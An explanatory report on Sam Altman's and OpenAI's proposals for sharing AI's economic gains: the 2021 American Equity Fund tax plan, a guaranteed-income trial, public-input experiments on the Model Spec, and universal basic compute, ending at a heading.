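# Sam Altman and OpenAI on sharing AI's gains and on democratic AI

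## The 2021 plan to make every American a shareholder

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015 as a research nonprofit, and used to run Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups. In 2019 OpenAI created a company that could raise money from investors. In 2021 the nonprofit controlled this company, whose investors could earn profits only up to a cap that OpenAI has since removed.

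In 2021, Altman argued that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would move income and bargaining power from people who work (labor) to people who own assets such as shares and land (capital). When a machine takes over a task, the pay for that task goes to the machine's owner. Earlier technologies also created new jobs, which pulled wages back up. According to *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026), automation lowers labor's share of income unless new tasks for humans appear. Unlike earlier machines, AI may be able to learn the new tasks too. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) analyzes the extreme case, in which capital's share approaches all income and what people receive comes to depend only on what they own.

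### From cheap labor to taxes on assets

In the essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, published on March 16, Altman (2021) expected the price of many kinds of labor to fall toward zero once AI could do much of the work that people now do. Goods should get cheaper too, because labor is a large part of what most of them cost to make. Altman's example is a house that robots build with solar power and materials from the site, on land the buyer already owns. The house would cost little more than renting the robots, and the rent would be low if other robots had made them.

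The title refers to Moore's law, the pattern by which computer chips doubled in power for the same price about every two years. Altman asked readers to imagine housing, education, food and clothing halving in price every two years, for decades. At that rate, a $320,000 house would cost $10,000 after ten years. William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, debated the essay with Altman in an online seminar and did not take this part literally. In the transcript, GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), Gale observed that a haircut takes as long as it did 300 years ago, and that health care and education also depend heavily on human contact. Gale added that it would already be a massive change if half the economy doubled its productivity every four years.

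Cheaper goods help only people who have some money, so Altman turned next to taxes. Governments have mostly tackled inequality with progressive income taxes, which take a larger share from people who earn more. Altman thought these had worked poorly and would soon work much worse, because many future jobs would create little economic value as we now measure it. He proposed taxing capital instead, in the two forms he expected to hold most future wealth: companies, especially those that use AI, and land.

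The case for taxing land comes from Henry George, an American journalist and economist of the late 1800s. Schwartz, in *The Georgist Roots of American Libertarianism* (2025), tells how George rode through the hills around Oakland, California, and heard that farmland was priced at more than a hundred times what it would have fetched a decade earlier. The land was unchanged, but a city had grown up beside it, and the owners stood to collect the gain. George therefore wanted to tax away the full rental value of land, excluding buildings, and to abolish all other taxes. Economists as far apart as Milton Friedman and Joseph Stiglitz have endorsed a land value tax for a more technical reason. The supply of land is fixed, so taxing it does not shrink it, whereas a tax on wages can discourage work and a tax on buildings can discourage building.

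### How the fund would work

Altman had proposed a looser version of the plan in November 2017, out of a similar worry that automation would concentrate wealth in a few hands. As Quartz reported, he suggested giving every adult citizen a yearly share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. *American Equity* proposed starting with a few hundred dollars per citizen and working up to 10 to 20 percent of GDP once GDP per head had doubled. The earlier plan lacked taxes to fund the payments, and the 2021 essay added them.

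Under the 2021 plan, a new American Equity Fund would collect two taxes every year. Companies above a valuation that Altman did not specify would give the fund shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value. Private landowners would pay, in dollars, 2.5 percent of the value of their land. The fund would distribute the dollars and shares to every citizen over 18, to use as they liked. Altman thought these taxes might replace most others over a long period.

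Altman preferred shares to a tax on profits because companies can disguise profits, defer them or move them abroad. He also hoped that people who owned a piece of Amazon would want Amazon to do well.

The easiest way for companies to pay would be to issue new shares, which dilutes existing shareholders. If a company has 1,000 shares and issues 2.5 percent more each year, it has 1,280 after ten years, and the original 1,000 make up 78 percent of the company. After 28 years they make up half. The original owners may still gain, because if the company doubles in value over the ten years, their 78 percent is worth 56 percent more than the whole company was at the start. This is why Altman insisted that the tax on companies stay well below their average growth rate.

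Several rules deal with ways of escaping the tax or abusing the payouts:

- Private companies with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue could let the tax build up for a limited number of years until they listed on a stock exchange. If they stayed private for long, they could settle in cash.
- A company that moved abroad would still owe the tax if a large enough percentage of its revenue came from America.
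- A constitutional amendment would fix the range of permitted tax rates, so that voters could not keep voting themselves more money.
- Citizens could not sell, pledge or borrow against their future payouts.
- The rates would rise gradually, and reach 2.5 percent only after GDP had grown 50 percent from its level when the law passed.

Land needs its own valuation rule because it is usually sold together with the buildings on it. Altman suggested that either federal assessors or the local governments that already assess property set the values. If too many sales in an area came in far from the official values, the government would reassess everything there. As a fallback, he would tax land and buildings together at a lower rate, which would give up part of the advantage of George's land tax. Some Pennsylvania cities already tax land and structures at different rates, but Schwartz notes that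 they reassess infrequently and that official values drift away from market prices. Altman has invested in Valuebase, a start-up that tries to improve assessment.

Altman conceded that the tax has one larger problem, which is that it gives companies a reason to pay money out to shareholders instead of investing it in growth, since money paid out no longer counts toward a company's market value.

### Where the $13,500 comes from

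Altman promised each of 250 million adults about $13,500 a year within a decade. The sum starts with $50 trillion of American companies and $30 trillion of private land. Altman assumed that both would double in ten years, and that the new tax would knock 15 percent off their value:

($50 trillion + $30 trillion) × 2 × 0.85 × 0.025 = $3.4 trillion a year

Divided among 250 million people, this comes to $13,600, so the arithmetic is correct. About $8,500 would come from companies as shares, and $5,100 from land as dollars. But the result is sensitive to the assumptions.

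| Change to the assumptions | Yearly payout per adult |
|---|---|
| None | $13,600 |
| Companies and land do not grow in value | $6,800 |
| The tax lowers values by a third, not 15 percent | $10,700 |
| Only half of company value lies above the tax threshold | $9,400 |
| The rate has climbed only halfway, to 1.25 percent | $6,800 |

The plan's projected payments depend most on the assumption that the value of US companies and land would double within a decade. Altman based this on the stock market's average growth over the past century, but admitted that for land it was somewhat faster than the historical rate.

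The 15 percent fall in price looks too small. If buyers want a 5 percent return, a plot that brings in $5,000 a year sells for $100,000. A yearly tax of 2.5 percent of the price comes out of that income, so buyers who still want 5 percent will pay only about $66,700, a third less. For the price to fall by just 15 percent, the land would have to yield around 14 percent a year. Much the same reasoning applies to shares, since every new issue takes part of all later dividends.

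The full rate would not apply until GDP had grown 50 percent, which by Altman's account last took 13 years, so a full payout within ten years assumes that AI speeds up the economy. Altman did not specify whether his doubling was before or after inflation. With inflation of 2 percent a year, $13,600 in ten years would buy what about $11,200 bought at the start. Altman instead expected technology to make each dollar buy more. If that happens, what the payout buys matters more than its dollar amount, but the promise then depends on his price forecast, which is the boldest part of the essay.

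### Gale's objections

Gale, a tax specialist, liked parts of the plan. At the GovAI seminar, he agreed that the income tax was the wrong tool because it has shifted from taxing capital toward taxing labor. Raising it to pay for the effects of AI would put more of the burden on the people AI was displacing. He also said he loved "the idea of making everybody an owner." He was not sympathetic to Bill Gates's proposal to tax robots, because a loose enough definition of a robot would include a washing machine.

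He had doubts about how the tax would be administered and whether people would avoid it. If the government taxes only companies and land, people can move their wealth into bank accounts, gold, art and yachts. Taxing those as well would require someone to value things every year that nobody is selling.

Altman answered that this was why he had proposed taxing companies rather than people. He said a tax on personal wealth would be great but too hard to run, whereas companies have a share price. He was content to leave a billionaire's yacht untaxed because it would not grow in value or compound. His reply is fair for listed companies, but it does not help with private companies, which have no daily share price, or with land, which would need assessors under the plan in his own essay.

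Gale suggested combining a tax on consumption with a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. With a 20 percent tax on spending and a $10,000 annual payment, for example, someone who spends $30,000 a year would pay $6,000 in tax and end up $4,000 ahead, while someone who spends $200,000 would end up $30,000 behind. Gale had found in earlier work that this combination can be more progressive than the income tax. But he also pointed out that people who save their wealth to found a dynasty do not pay the tax. Ownership could therefore keep concentrating, which was Altman's original concern.

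Anton Korinek, the economist who moderated the debate, has since moved closer to Gale's position. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, he and Lockwood favor taxing human consumption first and taxing AI systems directly later, when those systems produce most of the economy's value and absorb a growing share of its resources. They also agree with half of Altman's plan. According to a summary of the paper, *Korinek & Lockwood — Public Finance in the Age of AI*, they would tax income from unimproved land heavily but exempt the normal return on capital.

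An audience member raised offshoring and asked how the "simple test" of American revenue would work in practice. Altman replied that companies already report revenue by region, and that he hoped for a single worldwide rate, which he called "probably a pipe dream." Gale was less concerned, since the United States already taxes foreign companies on their American income. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht 2026) summarizes an essay by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, who think the international problem is central. They expect labor's share of income to go to zero and see a global tax on capital as nearly the only way to stop extreme inequality.

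Cash is simpler to hand out than shares. Gale thought the choice would make little difference in the short run, but guessed that people would be more likely to save shares. Altman argued that if Amazon rose 25 percent, someone who had been given $3,000 in cash would resent Jeff Bezos, while someone who had been given a share of Amazon would be pleased. He has since suggested a third option, giving people computing power. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* argues that, in theory, giving everyone capital can lead to the same distribution of income as taxing capital to fund a basic income. Under the tax, however, a few people still own the capital, and they have a strong incentive to hide it and to lobby against letting the basic income keep pace. This prediction is speculative, but it supports giving people ownership without relying on how they feel about shares.

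Altman told the GovAI audience to take his technological predictions seriously, but said that "my economic and policy predictions are probably bad." His 2021 forecast that programs would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years has come true.

*Re: Sam Altman's American Equity*, a response to the 2017 proposal published on HackerNoon, makes a more personal criticism. It argues that Altman had an ideal chance to try the scheme on his own company when OpenAI took on investors in 2019, but let the profits go to wealthy backers instead. The criticism also has some force against the 2021 plan, because no law stops a company from giving away 2.5 percent of its shares each year. A pilot at one company would have been mostly symbolic, since giving away 2.5 percent of a $20 billion company would provide each American adult with $2 a year. But it would have shown whether anyone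 can run such a scheme. OpenAI did not return to public shareholding until the 2026 talks about a public wealth fund. Altman did, however, help pay for an experiment with cash.

### The cash experiment

OpenResearch, a nonprofit research lab that Altman backed, organized a large American trial of a guaranteed income. The University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study* reports that the payments came to almost $40 million, including $24 million from OpenAI. The 19th (2024) reports that Altman and OpenAI together gave more than $24 million, and that the lab runs independently of both.

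*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes the design. Two nonprofits enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in northern Illinois and north central Texas. Their household incomes were at most three times the federal poverty level and averaged about $29,900. A randomly chosen third received $1,000 a month, with no conditions, from November 2020 to October 2023. The rest received $50 a month and served as the comparison group. According to an earlier version of the paper, most had answered a letter that promised "$50 or more" a month, so they did not sign up expecting the larger sum. Around 96 percent were still answering surveys near the end, an unusually high share for a three-year study.

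In the January 2026 version of their paper, Vivalt and colleagues estimate that recipients were 4.1 percentage points less likely to be employed than the comparison group, worked one to two hours less a week, and had about $1,800 less in annual personal income, excluding the payments. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. For each dollar received, the household earned about 28 cents less. Recipients spent the extra time mainly on leisure and did not find better jobs.

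These figures have changed since the July 2024 abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *The employment effects of a guaranteed income* (2024) reproduces. That abstract reported drops of 2.0 percentage points in employment and $1,500 in income, and OpenResearch still shows the 2-point figure on its site. The estimated drop in employment is 2.3 points using survey answers alone and 6.6 points using state payroll records alone. The researchers prefer a combination of the two.

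Other trials have had different results. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a review from the American Enterprise Institute, finds an average rise of 0.8 percentage points in employment across 30 randomized American pilots. But only four of those paid 500 people or more. The OpenResearch trial was bigger and longer than most, so its result deserves more weight than that of any single small pilot.

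The effect on work may depend on age. In *With Stronger Income Support, Young Adults Shifted Focus From Work to School*, the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank, stresses that recipients in their 20s replaced most of the lost work with education, and that it found no detectable effect on employment among those aged 30 to 40. Vivalt and colleagues see hints of the same pattern but treat it as only suggestive, because the gains in education are generally not significant after their statistical corrections.

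Recipients reported spending about $284 a month more than the comparison group, and the researchers suspect the true figure is higher. The 19th reports that $67 of the increase went to food. Recipients' well-being improved in the first year, then returned to the comparison group's level. *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* (Krause, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) found that parents spent more on their children and supervised them more closely, but school results did not noticeably improve.

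There are still few results from after the payments ended. In the payroll records, the gap in work and earnings shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Bartik, Broockman and colleagues plan to follow outcomes through March 2026, according to *Design for "The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers"*. The AEA RCT Registry (2026), where economists record their trials, added that plan in July 2026 and listed the trial as completed.

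The trial paid $12,000 a year, close to Altman's $13,500, so it is decent evidence of how low-income adults under 40 respond to that much money. On the whole, they do not stop working. The trial is also relevant to a worry that the economist Daniel Susskind raised at the GovAI seminar, that unearned income might erode the sense that everyone contributes. OpenResearch reports that, if anything, recipients came to see work as more important.

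The trial cannot show what happens when everyone gets the money. A thousand recipients are too few to affect wages, rents or prices, but payments to 250 million people could affect all three. Donors and grants paid for the trial, while the money for Altman's dividend would come from taxes on companies and land. The recipients also knew that the payments would stop after three years, and pay for low-wage workers was rising fast during the trial. Altman's dividend is meant for an economy with much less demand for human work, where it would matter less if people worked fewer hours.

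For a plan about ownership, though, the most relevant result may be that people saved so little. Vivalt and colleagues found that recipients spent nearly all of the money or used it to work less, and ended the three years with hardly any more wealth than the comparison group. Altman's plan lets people sell the shares they have already received, but not their future payouts. If poorer citizens sold their shares as quickly as these recipients spent their cash, the shares would end up back with people who could afford to keep them. A yearly payment might encourage more saving than a monthly one. But nobody in the trial received shares, so it didn't test Gale's guess that people would hold on to them.

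## Asking the public how AI should behave, 2023 to 2026

The American Equity Fund would have shared the wealth that AI creates without giving anyone a say in what AI does. On May 25, 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in letting the public set rules for AI. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), which announced the grants, argued that laws leave much of a chatbot's behavior open, and that "no single individual, company, or even country should dictate these decisions."

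It suggested questions for the teams to work on. How far should an assistant adapt to its user's tastes? When, if ever, should it give medical, financial or legal advice? If someone asks for pictures of "a CEO," how varied should the people in them be? Should answers about women's rights depend on where the user lives?

OpenAI defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates and transparently decides on an outcome. (The company's later phrase "democratic AI" means AI built on American-led infrastructure and does not involve votes.) The grants covered only how models behave, because OpenAI could test such rules by comparing versions of a model. They did not cover how AI's benefits are distributed, Altman's subject in 2021. The results would not bind the company, "at least for now." OpenAI also asked applicants to guard against "participation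 washing," or consulting people for show.

Nearly 1,000 teams applied, and a committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts picked ten. The grants totaled $1 million, far less than Altman and OpenAI gave to the cash experiment.

### Five statements for a hundred people

In most votes, someone writes the options beforehand. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, give the example of the Brexit referendum, where voters could not choose a compromise because none was on the ballot. With an OpenAI grant, the researchers tried having a language model write the options after people explained their views in their own words.

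Their pilot took up the question about adapting to users' tastes. A hundred US residents, chosen to reflect the population's mix of age, gender and race, answered four open questions and rated six sample statements. OpenAI's GPT-4 then did two jobs. It drafted statements that groups of participants might endorse, and it predicted how each person would rate each draft. To get five statements, each speaking for 20 people, the procedure went like this:

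1. Look for the statement that some 20 people would all rate as highly as possible.
2. Add it to the list, and set aside the 20 people who should like it most.
3. Repeat with the remaining 80 people, then 60, until everyone has a statement.

Fish and colleagues proved that this gives a form of proportional representation, which they call balanced justified representation. Suppose a list of *k* statements has to represent *n* people, with each statement assigned to an equal share of them. The list fails if some group of at least *n/k* people would all rate the same statement at or above some level, but all rate their assigned statements below it. For example, if five statements had to represent 100 people, and 40 of those people cared only about accuracy and disliked every statement about privacy, at least two of the five would have to be about accuracy, whereas a majority vote could leave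 those 40 people with none.

The proof starts with any group of 20 people who all like the same statement, in the first round in which the procedure sets one of them aside. The whole group was available until then, so the procedure could have picked their statement. The statement it did pick must be one that the 20 people assigned to it rate at least as highly, including the member it set aside. So at least one person in the group has no complaint.

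According to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), no other method of this kind yet had a provable guarantee of representation. But the proof assumes that the language model drafts and predicts perfectly. In a later version of their paper, Fish and colleagues tested a newer model's predictions of opinions about abortion. The predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When two real ratings differed, the model ordered them correctly about 87 percent of the time. These predictions are good but imperfect, so the real procedure only approximates the one in the proof.

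Four of the five statements from the pilot were about privacy and users' control over their data, and one was about not giving false information. The researchers then showed the list to a new sample of 100 people and matched 20 of them to each statement. Seventy-five said their statement captured their view "perfectly," and 18 said "mostly."

This was a fairly easy test, because few people object to privacy or accuracy. The repetition seems to reflect what people wrote, since 72 of the original 100 mentioned privacy or user control without prompting. The five statements also leave the decision to someone else. A company could follow all five because they are compatible, but it would still have to choose what to do about abortion.

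### Rules that both parties accept

Konya, Schirch and colleagues went further and wrote complete policies. Their process, described in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), drew on peace negotiations, where mediators start from whatever the two sides already agree on. They ran it three times with the American public, on medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts.

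Each run began with 250 to 300 people, who read some background, typed answers to open questions and voted on one another's answers. Participants couldn't each read hundreds of answers, so software estimated the missing votes from the ones people had cast. The team then ranked each answer by its support in the demographic group that liked it least. An answer with 90 percent support among Democrats and 40 percent among Republicans would score 40 and rank below an answer with 60 percent support in both parties.

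GPT-4 turned the top answers into draft clauses, and the team chose which to keep. Experts revised the draft, and a second group of 250 to 300 people commented on it. Another 1,000 people then voted on each clause and on the policy as a whole.

| Policy | People recruited | Cost of recruiting them | Overall support | Support in the least favorable group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 1,500 | $12,000 | 75% | 70% |
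| Wars and conflicts | 1,600 | $9,651 | 81% | 75% |
| Vaccines | 1,600 | $9,544 | 78% | 72% |

The vaccine result is the most impressive, because the team chose that topic to test whether the process could cope with a political divide. Under one clause of the vaccine policy, AI models should trust medical journals over drug companies where the two conflict. The least popular clause in any of the policies, with 63 percent support, was that models should share medical research but not diagnose or recommend treatment.

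These figures come from people who had just studied the policy, and a poll of people who hadn't might find less support. Konya and colleagues report that support rose each time after participants went through the clauses one by one. The voters also had no other policy to compare it with, so the result shows that most of them found these rules acceptable, not that they preferred them to OpenAI's.

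The people running the process also had a lot of influence. They wrote the background material, picked the clauses, and found the experts through their personal networks. The researchers list this as a limitation and suggest stricter procedures and more transparency.

### OpenAI's lessons

In January 2024 OpenAI reviewed all ten grant projects in *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). Most teams had struggled to reach people with little internet access. Some found that participants recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others, and that optimists were also more favorable toward how the models behaved. Relying on online recruits could therefore make the public seem more satisfied with an AI company's models than it is. A team from Rappler, a news organization in the Philippines, held discussions in person as well as online, but the available speech-recognition tools transcribed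 Filipino languages poorly.

Many teams also found that opinions changed often, even from one day to the next. Some of this may be noise from small samples, but if opinions really do change this often, a company cannot ask once and treat the answer as settled. The Democratic Fine-Tuning team looked for something more stable than opinions. Its chatbot presented people with scenarios and wrote up the values behind their answers as "value cards" for them to review.

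OpenAI saw a tension between reaching a consensus and representing diverse views. Of the two projects above, Collective Dialogues favors consensus. It finds rules that most people in every large group can accept, but cannot produce one where there is no common ground. In every session, a few people objected to any limits on which questions an AI assistant may answer, and the majority outvoted them. Generative Social Choice favors representation. It gives a large enough minority its own statement, but does not settle on a rule.

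OpenAI announced a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models. The team then had two members, the researcher Tyna Eloundou and the product manager Teddy Lee. A reporter for VentureBeat asked whether the effort was more than a "PR stunt" by a company under growing scrutiny from regulators. Eloundou admitted that many would call the goal a "moonshot," but said that democracy itself is complicated and messy. Lee called it a continual effort, like democracy, and said that outside teams could help OpenAI see its blind spots. The reporter was mostly persuaded. But these replies were about how hard the task is, and a company could work hard at collecting opinions and still ignore them. What OpenAI did with the results is a better test of whether the effort was a PR stunt.

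### The public and the Model Spec

The main place for public input to take effect is the Model Spec, a document that has described since 2024 how OpenAI wants its models to behave. When OpenAI updated the Spec in February 2025, it mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people and said it hoped to consider much broader public input. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, gives the fullest account of such a study.

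OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people who could read English, from 19 countries, with around a third in the United States. Participants did not read the Spec. Each looked at 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ, ranked four possible answers to each prompt, and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. They agreed most about honesty, fairness and objectivity, and least about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

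The 80 percent figure does not mean that 80 percent of the public approves of OpenAI's rules. OpenAI does not spell out whether the figure counts pairs of answers, but if it does, random guessing would score 50 percent. The result also depends on how GPT-5 interprets the Spec, which is often vague. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably affected that interpretation, so GPT-5's judgments may have matched people's partly because of that training, regardless of what the Spec says.

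OpenAI tried two methods of turning disagreements into new rules. In one, a model proposed changes to the Spec and kept those that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, which a model then checked against people's written reasons. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as that people would want the model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, but a researcher cannot read responses from millions of people.

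OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by a company that sells AI consulting, reproduces one of the adopted changes. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit the traits of particular people or groups. The new text allows political content for a broad audience and makes clear that this applies to any topic, politician or party.

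According to OwnYourAI, many participants also wanted more political content tailored to individuals, and a large share wanted erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI did not adopt the request for tailored political content because of the risk of targeted political persuasion on a large scale. It said that allowing erotica fit its intentions but needed more work on safeguards. So the change we can check clarified an existing rule, while OpenAI rejected or postponed the new freedoms people wanted.

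OpenAI's reasons were decent. Someone ranking four answers to one prompt has no reason to think about what happens when a campaign sends a million tailored messages. OpenAI could have raised that problem with participants in a longer process that included experts and time for discussion. It agreed that it needed more deliberation before making bigger changes. It also admitted that it never showed participants the final proposals, so it could not be sure it had understood their views.

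In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still said the company was investing in collective alignment to help keep humanity in control of AI. On October 29, OpenAI published a major revision of the Spec, organized around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty, human agency and care. There is no clear evidence that public input shaped the revision. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company made the change because smarter models take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

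The public may still have had some indirect influence. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions of the Model Spec in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so wording that OpenAI adopted after the 2025 survey could remain in the later one.

### Who has the last word

The 2025 survey was less democratic, by OpenAI's own definition, than the experiments OpenAI had funded in 2023. Survey participants judged answers alone and did not decide anything, whereas participants in Collective Dialogues saw each other's arguments and voted on a finished policy. OpenAI also chose the survey's prompts and the answers to be ranked, though it had let the 2023 teams write their own questions.

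OpenAI could refuse the results of both the grants and the survey, while the public could not. It said in 2023 that it did not intend the experiments to be binding, and in 2025 it warned that it was less likely to accept changes to its highest-ranking rules. This openness counts against the charge that it consulted for show, and the survey did lead to at least some changes in the text. But "public input" describes the work better than "democratic process." OpenAI could go further by choosing one limited question, such as how far chatbots should adapt to their users, and promising in advance to adopt what a representative panel decides.

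In August 2026, Altman set a higher standard for public involvement. He told the podcaster David Senra that he worried about a handful of companies or people controlling AI without anyone else having a say, and said, "The right approach is for people to deeply control the future" (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*). He also thought that fear of AI escaping human control could lead to this concentration of power, because frightened people might give up too much liberty for safety. Wheatley took this as a dig at Dario Amodei, head of the rival company Anthropic, who favors more government regulation.

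In October, on a podcast hosted by John Collison of the payments company Stripe, Altman argued against building a single superintelligence. Parekh (2026), in *AI: OpenAI's 'Trillion AIs' Future*, reports that Altman would rather have "a trillion AIs of slightly superhuman intelligence" join society. He reasoned that society is robust because many people cooperate and keep each other in check, and that many AIs could do the same.

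The obvious objection is that OpenAI is itself one of the few companies in control. Wheatley points out that its most powerful models remain closed, so outsiders cannot download them and change their rules. In 2025 OpenAI released two smaller models that anyone can modify. Anthropic had released none by August 2026.

OpenAI also decides the rules for the closed models. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers adapt the model within them, and users direct its work within both. Users can change many of the defaults, but the Spec is still the only source of the top-level rules, as Mowshowitz notes. If most of Altman's trillion AIs were copies of a few models, they would share the same training and top-level rules, and would be much worse at keeping each other in check than a trillion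 independent minds.

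## Cheap computing power for people and countries, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's grants and surveys concerned how AI behaves. To share AI's gains, Altman had by 2024 moved from taxing assets, as the American Equity Fund would have done, to making AI so plentiful that everyone could afford it. His September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" treats scarcity as the main danger. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) quotes his warning that if too little gets built, countries could go to war over AI, and it would become "mostly a tool for rich people." His remedy was to make compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, cheap and abundant, which takes a lot of energy and chips.

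The argument is that when chips are scarce, the highest bidders get them, so a larger supply would let more people use AI. A critic at Fast Company Middle East thought AI was more likely to concentrate intelligence among the few with the resources and skills to apply it. New data centers may lower the price of AI, but they don't give people the skills to use it.

### Three claims about price and value

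In February 2025 Altman put numbers on the idea in *Three Observations*, an essay that makes three claims about the economics of AI:

1. A model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, chiefly compute and data. If ten times the resources add one step of intelligence, a hundred times add two steps and a thousand times add three.
2. The price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. Altman's evidence is the price per token, a fragment of text about three-quarters of a word long. It fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024.
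3. The value of AI to society grows "super-exponentially" with its intelligence, so each step multiplies the value by more than the last step did.

The GPT-4 example is steeper than the second claim requires, since a tenfold yearly fall comes to about 32-fold over 18 months. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted Altman as saying that OpenAI had cut the cost of each unit of intelligence by more than a factor of ten each year for five years. Ten more years of tenfold cuts would make today's AI ten billion times cheaper. This fits his forecast that anyone in 2035 should be able to command the intellectual capacity of everyone alive in 2025, if one AI in 2025 already had the intellectual capacity of one person.

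Altman used the third claim to explain why investment in AI should keep growing exponentially. Combined with the first claim, it also creates a problem for equality. If each tenfold increase in spending multiplied value by exactly ten, a pool of compute would be worth as much with one owner as split among a thousand. But if the multiplier keeps rising, it eventually passes ten, and the undivided pool becomes worth more. AI could then be cheap for everyone while whoever can afford the most gains a growing advantage. Altman gave no measurements for the third claim, though, so it is a weak basis for a forecast in either direction.

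Altman warned in the essay that "the balance of power between capital and labor could easily get messed up," and that this may require early intervention. He mentioned a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI, but thought that continuing to drive down the cost of intelligence might have the same effect. He also expected the price of land to rise, perhaps dramatically, but this time he did not propose taxing it.

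### How a compute budget would work

Altman had described the first remedy in May 2024 on *All-In*, a podcast hosted by technology investors. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People* quotes him wondering whether the future might look more like "Universal Basic Compute" than universal basic income. Everybody would get a slice of GPT-7's compute, a future model, and could use it, resell it or donate it, for example to cancer research. Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income* reports that he thought such a slice might be worth more than money because "you own like part of the productivity."

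In 2025 Altman described a larger version to the comedian and podcaster Theo Von, calling it a "crazy idea." According to eWeek's *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild*, every person on Earth would receive an equal share of part of the world's AI capacity, measured in tokens, to use, sell or pool with others. Rude Vulture's *Sam Altman explains how people will generate wealth if AI does everything* quotes his figure of a trillion tokens for each of eight billion people. He told Von that monthly checks would not be good for people, and that he would want an ownership share in what AI creates.

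If tokens sold for $1 per million, a trillion tokens would cost $1 million. Giving that many to each of the world's eight billion people would cost $8 quadrillion, around 70 times what the world produces in a year, so prices would have to be far lower before this was possible. If prices fell tenfold a year, a trillion tokens would cost $1,000 after three years and $10 after five.

So the two remedies conflict, because a fixed number of tokens sells for less as AI gets cheaper. The tokens would still do as much work, but selling them would no longer cover the rent. A fixed percentage of the world's capacity would hold its value better, because it would yield more tokens as companies built more data centers. That is closer to the ownership share Altman told Von he wanted.

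People can spend cash on food directly, but they would first have to find a buyer for their compute tokens. If billions of people who needed money sold their tokens at once, the price would drop, and the buyers would probably be the companies best able to profit from compute. Unlike a share in a company, a token can be used only once. Data-center owners are also unlikely to give away a large part of their capacity unless a government pays them or forces them to, so a compute budget on this scale would need some kind of tax.

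### Using AI and owning it

Cheap AI would clearly help more people use it, but its effect on income is less certain. If a bookkeeper charges a small shop $500 a month and AI can do the same work for $5, the shop saves $495 and the bookkeeper loses $500, although both can afford the same AI. The bookkeeper could use it to serve a hundred shops, but so could every other bookkeeper, and the shops may not need any of them. Workers get much of their bargaining power from being able to refuse to work, and a cheap substitute weakens that power. Paying for a service also doesn't give people a share of the company that sells it.

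Altman's best reply is to compare AI to the transistor, the tiny switch inside every computer chip. He wrote that few people think about transistor companies, yet the gains from transistors are very widely distributed. When many companies sell the same thing, competition makes them pass savings on to customers. If AI made medicine, education and legal help nearly free, people could live well on much less income.

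This has been true of many technologies, but it depends on competition. In 2026 Altman published principles for OpenAI in which he contrasted a future where a few companies control superintelligence with one where the power is spread among the people. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that he did not offer a third option, a range of competing providers. The transistor also mostly made workers more productive, whereas Altman assumed in 2021 that AI would replace many of them.

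Abundance also suits OpenAI better than a tax on its shares would. In a 2025 blog post, Altman argued that with limited compute, the world might have to choose between curing cancer and tutoring every student. The Decoder's *Sam Altman says scaling up compute is the "literal key"* reports that he also called more compute the key to OpenAI's revenue. This commercial interest does not make him wrong about prices, and he does not claim to have solved the larger problem. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*, reports that Altman said in March 2026 that nobody knows what to do about the balance of labor and capital.

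People and countries also differ in how much they use AI. In January 2026 George Osborne, a former British finance minister who now runs OpenAI's work with governments, reported that a typical power user relies on about seven times more of ChatGPT's "thinking capabilities" than a typical user. Among more than 70 countries with high usage, some used three times as much per person as others. Income did not explain all of this. *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026) lists Vietnam and Pakistan among the top users of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks. This supports Altman's view that poorer people will make good use of AI if they can get it, but OpenAI is measuring its own product, and heavy use does not show that people earn more.

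### What OpenAI offered governments

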